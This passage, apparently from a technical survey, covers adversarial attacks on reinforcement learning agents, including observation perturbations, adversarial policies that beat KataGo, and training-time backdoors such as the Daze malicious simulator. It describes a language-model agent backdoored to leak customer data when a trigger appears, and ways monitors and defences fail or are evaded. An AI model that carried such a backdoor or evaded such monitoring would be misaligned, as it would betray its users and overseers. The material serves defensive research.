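PPO had the worst record under attack despite a perfect one without an attack, so normal test drives would not have revealed its vulnerability. The criticality-aware policy gave up some speed for its protection, averaging 10.98 metres per second without an attack, compared with 12.97 for PPO. Its protection also weakened abruptly, with collisions increasing almost ninefold when the perturbation limit rose from 0.05 to 0.07. This is a problem for a defender who doesn't know how large the perturbations will be.

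The attacker in these tests had the same design as the one used in training. When Wei and colleagues removed the attacker's limit on the number of strikes, the policy still had 27% fewer collisions than a variant trained against continuous attacks, though it completed slightly fewer turns. This is some evidence of wider protection, but the attacker was not built to defeat this defence.

Xiong and Chang's results give reason for caution about other kinds of attack. They tested their own reimplementation of DARRL, an earlier defence trained against continuous perturbations. Under delays, it had an 18.6% collision rate, about the same as undefended SAC. Under more conventional perturbations, its rate was 32.2%, nearly twice SAC's. They did not test the criticality-aware method against delays.

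### Policy smoothing and its certificate

Each of these defences might fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Policy smoothing, by contrast, comes with a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, that covers every attack up to a given size. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) add fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it, in training and in use.

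The certificate limits the total perturbation over a whole episode, τ. To calculate the total, square every change to every reading, add up the squares and take the square root. If the smoothed policy reaches a return target with probability p when there is no attack, then under any attack of total size τ or less it reaches the target with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If τ equals σ, subtracting 1 leaves 0.645, and Φ(0.645) is about 0.74. If τ is twice σ, the guarantee falls to about 0.36. The theorem applies to any yes-or-no outcome of the episode, including whether there was a collision, so the target doesn't have to be a return.

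The guarantee is possible because a perturbation much smaller than the noise hardly changes the range of observations that the policy receives, so an outcome that was very likely without the attack remains fairly likely with it. For a single decision, the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) identifies the outcome that a given shift in the noise would affect most. An episode is harder to analyse because the attacker can see the earlier noise and adapt. Kumar and colleagues proved that an attacker who acts at random has no advantage over one who follows a fixed rule. They then proved that no such rule can push the probability below the level set by an extreme case, which follows the formula above and in which the attacker uses the entire budget on one number in the first observation. They also constructed a task in which an attack reaches exactly this bound, so nobody can improve the formula without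 assuming more about the task.

In the braking example, the smallest perturbation that flips the decision has size 0.06, combining an error of 0.048 in speed with one of 0.036 in gap. A budget of τ = 0.1 allows two such flips in an episode but not three, since 3 × 0.06² is more than 0.1². The attacker can choose when to use them. Proofs about a network's outputs can show that a single action will not change, but a guarantee about the whole episode built from such proofs fails if even one step fails. Kumar and colleagues' certificate allows some actions to change.

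Kumar and colleagues ran each smoothed policy for 10,000 episodes to estimate p. In a balancing task and a one-point version of Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed return under any attack was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under one particular attack. When they attacked the smoothed agents, the agents did much better than their guarantee, but it was unclear whether the guarantee was pessimistic or the attack was weak.

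Noise also makes the task harder. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing at σ = 0.10 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every policy tested. It proposes deploying the policies without smoothing and reporting the certificate only as a check on how steady their actions are. The certificate would then not cover the deployed policies, because it applies only to the smoothed ones.

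Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, tried to reduce this drawback through training. CAMP widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so it takes a larger perturbation to reverse their order. Adding this goal directly to value learning made the estimates too high, so they trained one network to estimate values normally and a second to imitate its choices while keeping the gap wide. In one version of the balancing task, CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also did considerably better in a motorway simulation, but the gains in Atari games were smaller. CAMP works only where the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, and it took about twice as long to train on most tasks.

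In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended certificates to a measure that gives extra weight to bad episodes:

(1/β) × log E[exp(β × return)], with β below zero

Moderately risk-averse training generally raised the certified values, but too much risk aversion lowered them. The reason may be what happened in a machine-maintenance task. Risk-averse policies repaired the machine earlier, so a misread level of wear was less likely to change the decision, but very risk-averse policies repaired it far too often. Even at β = −0.6, the strongest setting tested, training puts only mild extra weight on bad episodes. An agent that gets a return of 1 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other scores 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an agent that always gets 0.9. Li and colleagues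 also assume in their derivation that the attacker alters only the first observation, whereas Kumar and colleagues proved that considering this case was enough for their own derivation.

### What the certificates leave out

This kind of certificate is hard to apply to rare disasters. As with the braking agent, 10,000 collision-free trials without an attack would put a smoothed policy's collision rate below about one in 3,300. If τ equals σ, the formula then guarantees only that the rate under attack is below about one in 130. To guarantee a rate of one in a million under attack, engineers would have to show a rate of roughly one in 230 million when there is no attack.

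Long episodes are also a problem. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale with the length of a game. A constant perturbation of size e at each of T steps has a total size of e√T. To keep the total below σ over the 36,000 decisions in an hour of driving, the perturbation at each step would have to stay below about σ/190.

The budget also measures only the size of the change, so it fits false readings better than delayed ones. At 60 km/h, a distance reading that is one second old can be off by 16.7 metres. To cover an error that large, the certificate would need smoothing noise on a similar scale, which is comparable to the car's entire stopping distance of 14.2 metres.

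Finally, the theorem takes p as given, so if engineers measure p in a simulator, the reality gap affects the guarantee too.

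## Opponents that exploit the agent, in games and in network defence

To alter an agent's observations directly, an attacker usually needs access to its sensors or to the computer that processes their data. Another driver or player doesn't have this access but can still influence what the agent observes through their own actions. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail through ordinary, legal actions.

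### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, call the agent under attack the victim. Their method has three steps:

1. Freeze the victim's policy, so that it no longer learns.
2. Treat the victim as part of the environment. In state s the adversary picks action a, the victim picks action b with probability π(b | s), and the rules of the game determine the next state s′. Because π never changes, the chance of each next state depends only on s and a:

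   P(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

3. Reward the victim's failure. The adversary gets a positive reward at the end of a game it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws.

When the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, as in observation attacks. The attacker has to play against the victim many times but doesn't need its weights. Freezing the policy is also realistic, since retraining a safety-critical system after validation could introduce new faults.

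The victims were simulated robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversary won 86% by lying on the ground in contorted positions while the runner fell over. It had trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

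A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games, so the adversary was doing something more specific than behaving strangely.

The researchers then hid the opponent from the runner by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. This hurt the runner against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but the blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning almost entirely by influencing what the runner observed, rather than by physically blocking it. Extra observations help an agent in ordinary conditions, but they also give an opponent more ways to manipulate it. Humanoid victims, which observe many joints, were much more vulnerable than four-legged ones, which observe fewer.

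The attack's success varied. In a sumo game, where falling over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

Training a victim further against the adversary protected it from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new adversary that beat it, this time by physically interfering with it.

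### The attacks on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so a stronger agent might not have had the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

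The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started by playing at random, which would never beat a strong program, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary exploited the rules for ending and scoring a game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while a few of the adversary's stones remained inside territory that KataGo had nearly won. Under the computer scoring rules, that territory did not count. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a simple fix that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary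 lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the fixed program and got a different adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. This cyclic attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won all 1,048 games against the fixed program without search. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attack won 95.7% of 1,052 games. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a search that takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

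The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. In the games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. An alarm triggered by a drop in this estimate would usually have come too late.

People could also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players used cyclic attacks to beat several other strong programs. The adversary itself transferred less well, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. An attacker who cannot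 copy a closed system may therefore still be able to learn a strategy that works against it from an open one.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and his co-authors then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

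In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two new defences. For the first defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule might fail on large groups. They then tested each defence against newly trained attackers.

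| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
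| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. The other attacks were variations on the ring, and a human player could have handled any of them easily. The vision transformer also failed, so convolution cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that neither copy would choose.

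The defences had some effect. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker hardly ever won when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original attack had won 97% of games against the undefended program at that depth. Learning to beat known attacks also took much less computing than finding them, about one-eighteenth as much across the nine rounds. But a defender has to find every variant, because an attacker needs only one. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into its victim.

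*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the existing cyclic adversary's average success rate from 70% to 24%. It left other attack strategies to future work, so the 24% is comparable to KataGo's results against the old adversary, before anyone retrained that adversary. KataGo moved to a transformer design in 2026, and the analysis service AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is encouraging but concerns ordinary games, and it remains unclear whether a newly trained cyclic adversary would still beat the new networks.

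### Strong average play as evidence

In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than the best humans. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). The expert who used the cyclic attack won after giving KataGo nine stones. The two results involved different versions and settings of KataGo, but the gap between the handicaps is far too large for ordinary skill to explain.

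Ratings have the same weakness as average returns, because rare disasters hardly affect either. If one in every 10,000 opponents used a cyclic attack and won 97% of the time, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points.

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. There was good reason to expect otherwise, since idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that games like Go become more transitive at high levels of skill, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, three years of use by enthusiasts and professionals had not revealed KataGo's weakness. A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform against an opponent who has studied it, unless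 such opponents were already trying to beat it.

How far this carries over to other tasks is uncertain. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, since the rules allow few kinds of interference and playing well already means resisting an opponent, but Go programs trained by self-play may be unusually vulnerable. Training against a varied population of opponents, or with methods developed for poker and the board game Stratego, might produce more robust agents, though using a population would take more resources.

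Some exploitation is also unavoidable outside games with a winner and a loser. A pedestrian can delay any cautious car by standing in front of it, and the car is right to give way. An adversary trained against a driving agent should therefore be rewarded for causing a collision or another specified harm, not for causing delay.

### Attacks on teams of agents

In a cooperative team, an attacker may be able to cause harm by interfering with only a few members. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies teams trained by constrained reinforcement learning, with a shared reward and a budget for safety costs. The attack alters observations, so it is not an adversarial policy, but it takes into account how the other agents will react.

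The attacker has the team's policies and critics, which are networks that estimate future reward and cost. At each step, it looks for the actions by the compromised agents that would maximise the estimated cost, assuming the other agents adjust their actions to limit the damage. It then searches for small changes to the compromised agents' observations that would make them choose those actions.

In one test, six agents jointly controlled a simulated robot hand. The attacker compromised three randomly chosen agents and could change each observed value by up to 0.06. The table shows average totals per episode for four safety-training algorithms under the version of the attack that targets cost.

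| Algorithm | Cost, no attack | Cost, random changes | Cost, attack | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 552.4 |

For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random changes raised the safety cost as much as the attack did, but the attack was harder to notice. Random changes lowered the reward of both teams, while under attack the reward stayed slightly above normal, so an operator who watched only task performance would have seen nothing wrong. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one, which might reveal an attack that does not lower the reward.

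They also derived an upper limit on how much a one-step attack can increase the cost. This limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, so going from one agent to three would raise it ninefold. In the robot-hand test, the measured increase in cost grew by a factor of only about 1.6 to 3.2, depending on the algorithm.

Zhu and his co-authors argue that shared safety rules make agents more predictable and so easier to target. Their main experiments cannot show whether safety training made the teams more or less vulnerable, because all four teams had it and there were no ordinarily trained teams for comparison. The results do show that meeting a cost limit in normal operation did not guarantee that a team would meet it under attack.

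### Agents that defend computer networks

An agent that defends a computer network against attackers typically receives alerts and other signs of activity on the network's machines. It then chooses whether to investigate a machine, remove malicious software, restore the machine to a clean state or set up a decoy. Each response has a drawback. For example, a machine is unavailable to its users while it is being restored, and an agent that shut everything down would keep intruders out but make the network useless.

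Much of the research uses CybORG, a simulator in which a "blue" agent defends a network against a "red" one. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, public competitions for automated defenders. In the second challenge, CAGE 2, each defender faced scripted attackers, which follow hand-written rules, and was scored over 100 episodes at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps).

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes how one such defender trains. The attacker and defender each take one action per step in games of 200 steps. The defender learns with PPO, the algorithm that Gleave's team used for its adversaries. The attacker switches at random between two groups of target machines, so the defender cannot rely on memorising one route. Training lasts 500,000 steps, or 2,500 full games.

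A defender that does well against those scripts may have learned their particular patterns. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tested this by introducing new attackers without retraining the defenders. Its agents represent the network as a graph of machines and connections, which is meant to help them learn rules that apply beyond one layout. They scored somewhat below the leading models in the original competition, but adapted well to the new attackers and exploited their weaknesses. In another test, defenders trained against one of the competition's attackers were tested against both. They performed about as well against the unseen attacker as an earlier competition-style agent, so the graph did not give a clear advantage in every test.

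An unseen attacker is still a much easier test than one trained to exploit the defender. KataGo's May 2023 network won all 50 games against the old adversary but lost almost half against a retrained one. A network defender could be tested the same way, by freezing it, training an attacker against it, and reporting how the attacker's win rate rises with training. This need not take much computation in a simulator. Gleave's adversaries trained for 20 million steps, 40 times as many as the CAGE 2 defender above. A private company's defender would be harder for an outsider to copy than KataGo, and repeated practice on the live network might reveal the attacker. But a defender sold to many companies would be easier to obtain and study.

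The simulator is another source of doubt. CybORG's simulated games reduce an intrusion to a short list of actions with programmed effects, while a real intrusion involves software, delays and users. Researchers can get closer to real conditions with emulation, which runs real operating systems and programs on virtual machines.

The best recent evidence comes from *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026), which tested defenders in a cyber range, a virtual network built for exercises. The network layouts varied, and the tests included an automated attacker and simulated users. The defenders had to keep the attacker out of the machines while limiting disruption. Those trained with reinforcement learning were more efficient overall than a hand-written policy and came closest to the performance of human operators.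 They could also handle a changing number of machines without retraining, which matters because real networks change constantly. This is evidence that learned defenders can work on realistic software, though the attacker was automated and the network was built for the test.

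## Hidden behaviour planted during training

The attackers who beat KataGo had to find a weakness that was already there. Someone who can interfere with an agent's training can create one. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, distinguish two ways of doing this. Poisoning makes the agent worse at its task in general, or steers it towards a different one, and developers often notice quickly. A backdoor leaves normal behaviour intact until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. A poisoned braking agent might brake late for everyone, while a backdoored one might brake perfectly except when the pedestrian carries a yellow umbrella. (The terms overlap in practice, because attackers usually plant backdoors by corrupting a small share of the training data, and researchers call that share the poisoning rate.)

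### Success and stealth

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mathematically defines the attacker's two aims, success and stealth. Success is the probability that the agent takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present. Stealth is how closely the agent's return without the trigger matches that of a normally trained agent.

Developers usually accept or reject an agent on its return, so a stealthy backdoor passes their tests almost by definition. More of the same tests hardly help, because the attacker can choose a trigger that practically never appears by chance. For example, a patch of 3 × 3 greyscale pixels has 256⁹ possible patterns, or about 5 × 10²¹. A network will probably also respond to similar patterns, so a tester wouldn't need an exact match, but random search can still do very badly. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026)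 tried random opponent moves against simulated humanoid robots with backdoors, for up to 1,000 episodes per attempt, and only 3% of attempts found a working trigger. The figure was 59% for four-legged robots, probably because they can move in fewer ways.

### Changing rewards and observations

*TrojDRL* (2019) introduced backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, using Atari games. During training, the attacker intercepts what the game sends to the agent and adds a small patch to the corner of a few images. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the attacker replaces the reward with a high one, and otherwise with a low one. Both stay within the game's normal range. Training makes an action more likely when it earns more than the average action in the same state, so the agent learns a second rule, to take the attacker's action, that applies only when the patch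 is present. Corrupting 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to plant the backdoor.

In Breakout with no patch on the images, agents trained under three versions of the attack lasted an average of 621 to 741 steps before losing a life, compared with 613 for a normal agent. With the patch on every image, they lasted 20 to 26 steps, while the normal agent lasted 723. Two versions also overrode the agent's actions during training, but the third did about as much damage without doing so.

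Later attacks used their access more efficiently. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes BadRL, which corrupts only the states that most influence learning, and SleeperNets, which selects what to alter after an episode is complete. But Rathbun and colleagues note that attacks like SleeperNets often need malware that can reach the training computer's memory. Liu and colleagues object that an attacker with this much access would hardly need a backdoor.

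### A malicious simulator

Many robotics simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's code calculates the reward. A malicious simulator of this kind cannot read or change rewards. Rathbun and colleagues designed an attack for this setting, called Daze, which uses the developer's reward function to train the agent in the hidden behaviour.

Suppose the attacker wants the braking agent to leave the brake alone whenever it sees a certain sticker. During training, the simulator does the following:

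1. On a small share of steps, it adds the sticker to the observation.
2. If the agent leaves the brake alone, the simulator doesn't advance. It shows the same scene without the sticker, and the agent chooses again.
3. If the agent brakes, the simulator applies random brake settings for the next several steps, whatever the agent chooses.

Random braking causes collisions and needless stops, which the developer's reward function penalises. Not braking brings no penalty in training, because the agent always gets a second chance. The agent therefore learns that not braking is the best response to the sticker, and it also fails to brake on a real road, where it gets no second chance.

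Rathbun and colleagues proved that this attack works for any task in which acting at random is never optimal. Any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator achieves both of the attacker's aims: it always takes the attacker's action when the trigger appears, and it is also optimal at the original task. Real training only approximates an optimal policy, so they also measured the results in simulation.

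| Task | Steps with trigger in training | Attack success | Return without trigger, backdoored | Return, normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert (Atari) | 0.3% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.3% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |
| Two-legged runner | 1% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopping robot | 1% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Robot at an intersection | 1% | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Robot waiter | 1% | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

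The random actions affected a further 0.1% to 2.3% of training steps. The waiter's return fell by 11%, but the backdoored waiters' returns varied by more than that, so a developer might not find the fall suspicious. For the runner and the hopping robot, the trigger was an extra number added to the observation, which is probably easier to learn than an object in a camera image. The intersection and waiter tasks used images.

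The researchers then transferred those two policies to real robots, with a foam plus sign hanging from the ceiling as the trigger. At the intersection, the robot normally waited for another robot to cross, but drove into it when the foam was in view. The waiter, which was balancing a ball on a plate, spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The evidence is videos and speed recordings, so there is no measured success rate on hardware, and the rooms closely matched the simulator. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reports another attack on a real robot, using printed triggers. A planted behaviour can therefore survive the move from simulator to hardware.

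### An untrusted training partner

Liu and colleagues' supply-chain attack works through a pretrained opponent that a developer downloads for an agent to practise against, so the attacker needs no control over the simulator. The opponent makes only legal moves and usually tries to win, but occasionally it stands still for four steps, which is the trigger. A small network works out from the screen how the agent responded. If the agent made the attacker's chosen moves, the opponent starts losing on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the agent's fist. The agent's reward rises, so its training algorithm reinforces the response. Once the opponent has given away a set amount of reward, it goes back to playing normally. After training, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it to set off the response.

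The table shows results for agents trained with PPO and a trigger injection rate of 3%. Agents without memory saw only the ten most recent images.

| Game | Memory | Trigger success | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger moves on 10% of steps | Return, trigger moves on 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Yes | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Boxing | No | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
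| Surround | Yes | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Surround | No | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Pong | Yes | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Pong | No | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |

Liu and colleagues' headline figures, success above 90% and a fall in return of more than 80%, come from the first row. The return falls that much only when the opponent spends 30% of its time on trigger moves, which an observer might notice. When the opponent spends 10% of its time on them, the return falls by 18%. Memory probably helps the attack because the bribe arrives some time after the moves that earn it.

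The attack is also less stealthy than Daze in some games. Pong agents without memory scored an average of 18.9 after training with an honest partner, 15.3 at an injection rate of 3%, and 12.2 at 5%. At 1% the score barely dropped, but the trigger worked only a third of the time. A developer who had trained a comparison agent with a trusted partner might therefore notice something wrong. Inspecting the download might also help, since the malicious opponent must track its score and switch between behaviours, which requires more than an ordinary network file. To argue that the threat is realistic, Liu and colleagues cite supply-chain attacks on other kinds of software, not a known case in reinforcement learning.

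### Why more training may not remove a backdoor

A backdoor can survive further training on clean data. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this on a language-model agent that handles retail customer requests by calling software tools. They first trained it on about 4,000 recorded tasks plus 5% poisoned ones. When the trigger text appeared, the agent sent private customer data to an outside server 99.7% of the time. They then gave it three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing the task. Its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time.

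The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the agent had no cause to misbehave and there was no misbehaviour to correct. Even if it had appeared, the agent could have leaked the data and still collected the full reward by completing the task. A reward that penalised leaks would fix this only if the trigger also appeared in the tasks.

Liu and colleagues had slightly more success with one of their game-playing agents. Another 128,000 training steps against normal opponents cut the trigger's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%. That is still far too high for a safety-critical use, and the developer could not measure the rate without knowing the trigger.

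### Searching for the trigger

Some defences look for the trigger before deployment. *TrojDRL* tried two that were developed for image classifiers. One groups the network's internal responses to the training data and looks for a suspicious cluster, but there were too few poisoned examples to form one. The other, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small patch that pushes the network towards a particular output. It recovered a recognisable trigger from an agent trained to take one chosen action, but not from one trained to act randomly.

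Chen and colleagues treat the search for triggers as a planning problem. Their program tries sequences of opponent moves in a simulator and concentrates on those that most reduce the agent's return. It has to query the agent, but it needs neither the agent's weights nor clean data. Within 1,000 episodes, it found a trigger in 99.7% of attempts on the humanoid robots, compared with 61% for PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains an opponent to find triggers. On a simulated wireless network, where the backdoors rarely responded even to their own triggers, the rates were 73.5% and 12%. The program found no triggers in clean agents.

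This method looks for any sequence that makes the agent fail, and Gleave's adversaries found such sequences for agents that nobody had tampered with. A positive result may therefore reveal an ordinary weakness rather than a planted one, though the agent would be unsafe either way. A negative result is harder to interpret because the search can miss rare triggers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If each attempt had an independent 73.5% chance of success, three attempts would miss the trigger about 2% of the time. But repeating the search does not help if it varies only an opponent's moves and the trigger is a physical object, such as a piece of foam.

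Finding a trigger also doesn't guarantee a good repair. Chen and colleagues' system plans a replacement action whenever it detects trigger moves it has already found. Under attack, this raised the humanoid's win rate from 35% to 53%, above the 47% of a clean agent. For the four-legged robot, the win rate reached only 31%, compared with 40% for PolicyCleanse, which retrains the agent.

### Watching for abnormal behaviour

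Other defences monitor the agent in use, without needing to know the trigger. BehaviorGuard, from Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, records the probability that the policy gives each action in clean runs. For every later step it calculates

drift = ½ × sum over actions of ((p − μ)/σ)²

Here p is the action's current probability, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation in the clean runs. Suppose an agent can only brake or not brake, and its braking probability averages 0.3 in those runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probability jumps to 0.9, both actions are six standard deviations from their averages and the drift is 36, compared with an average of 1 in clean runs.

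After five high scores in a row, BehaviorGuard starts giving each action a 50% chance of being replaced by the most common action at the same step number in clean runs. This restored almost all of the lost performance in Atari games, but it would be a poor fallback for a car, because knowing what a car usually does 12 seconds into a journey is little help in deciding what it should do now. Waiting for five high scores would also take half a second at ten decisions a second, and a car at 60 km/h travels 8 metres in that time.

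Yu and colleagues compared BehaviorGuard with BIRD and SHINE, which reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. On their scale, 100% means a full return to clean performance.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 88% | 107% | 105% |
| Bounded changes to rewards | 64% | 72% | 109% |
| Sequence of patches, one agent | 74% | 88% | 98% |
| Sequence of actions, cooperative team | 82% | 84% | 95% |

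SHINE's results may be hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used its official code and exchanged emails with its first author, but could not reach its published performance on Atari games. BehaviorGuard has not yet been tested against an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep drift low. Yu and colleagues also say it may need recalibrating when the agent meets new opponents.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses a statistical model that learns which combinations of state and action are normal and becomes less certain about unfamiliar ones. Its average AUROC over seven games was 0.86, both for patches and for triggers made of an opponent's moves. When Guo and Huang hard-coded the backdoors, the AUROC of Neural Cleanse and PolicyCleanse fell to about 0.5, while PolicyGuard's stayed at about 0.87. As with the robot arm that dropped boxes, a good AUROC does not show that the alarm would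 come in time.

BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard both need clean runs for comparison. A developer whose only simulator contains Daze cannot record any, because the trigger also appears in the supposedly clean runs. A poorly matched baseline can also cause false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity linked to changes in a language model's weights. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless airline customer-service tasks, because its calibration data differed from the real tasks.

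### Provable defences

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It finds the main patterns of variation in clean observations and removes everything else from each new observation before the policy receives it. The guarantee depends on having enough clean data and on a trigger that lies outside those patterns, so an attacker can evade the defence by building the trigger from ordinary features of the scene. Rathbun and colleagues report that earlier work broke both this defence and BIRD with evasive triggers.

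Estimates of how much this defence lowers an agent's score when the trigger is absent differ widely. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it raised a backdoored agent's Breakout score from 33 to 221 with the trigger present, but cut the score from 445 to 212 without it. Chen and colleagues found a much smaller loss without the trigger, from 22.9 to 21.5. The two studies used different game settings, so a developer would have to measure the loss for each system.

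The certificate for policy smoothing also covers backdoored policies, because it does not depend on how they were trained, but it covers only small perturbations. Turning a 3 × 3 patch from black to white, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a perturbation of size √9 = 3 in a single image and of size 30 over 100 images. Smoothing noise on that scale would hide the image. The certificate does not cover Liu and colleagues' trigger, because the opponent actually stands still and the agent observes it correctly.

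### Checking suppliers and simulators

Developers can also try to keep backdoors out. Provenance checks record where each component came from, and a digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file since its supplier released it. These measures protect against tampering with an honest supplier's simulator, but not against Daze or the malicious training partner if the supplier is the attacker, because the signature would be genuine.

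Rathbun and colleagues know of no existing defence that applies directly to Daze. They recommend open-source or in-house simulators because developers can inspect the code, but warn that inspection can miss an attack. Legitimate simulators often add random noise to observations and actions to make agents more robust, and an attacker could hide both the trigger and the random actions in this noise.

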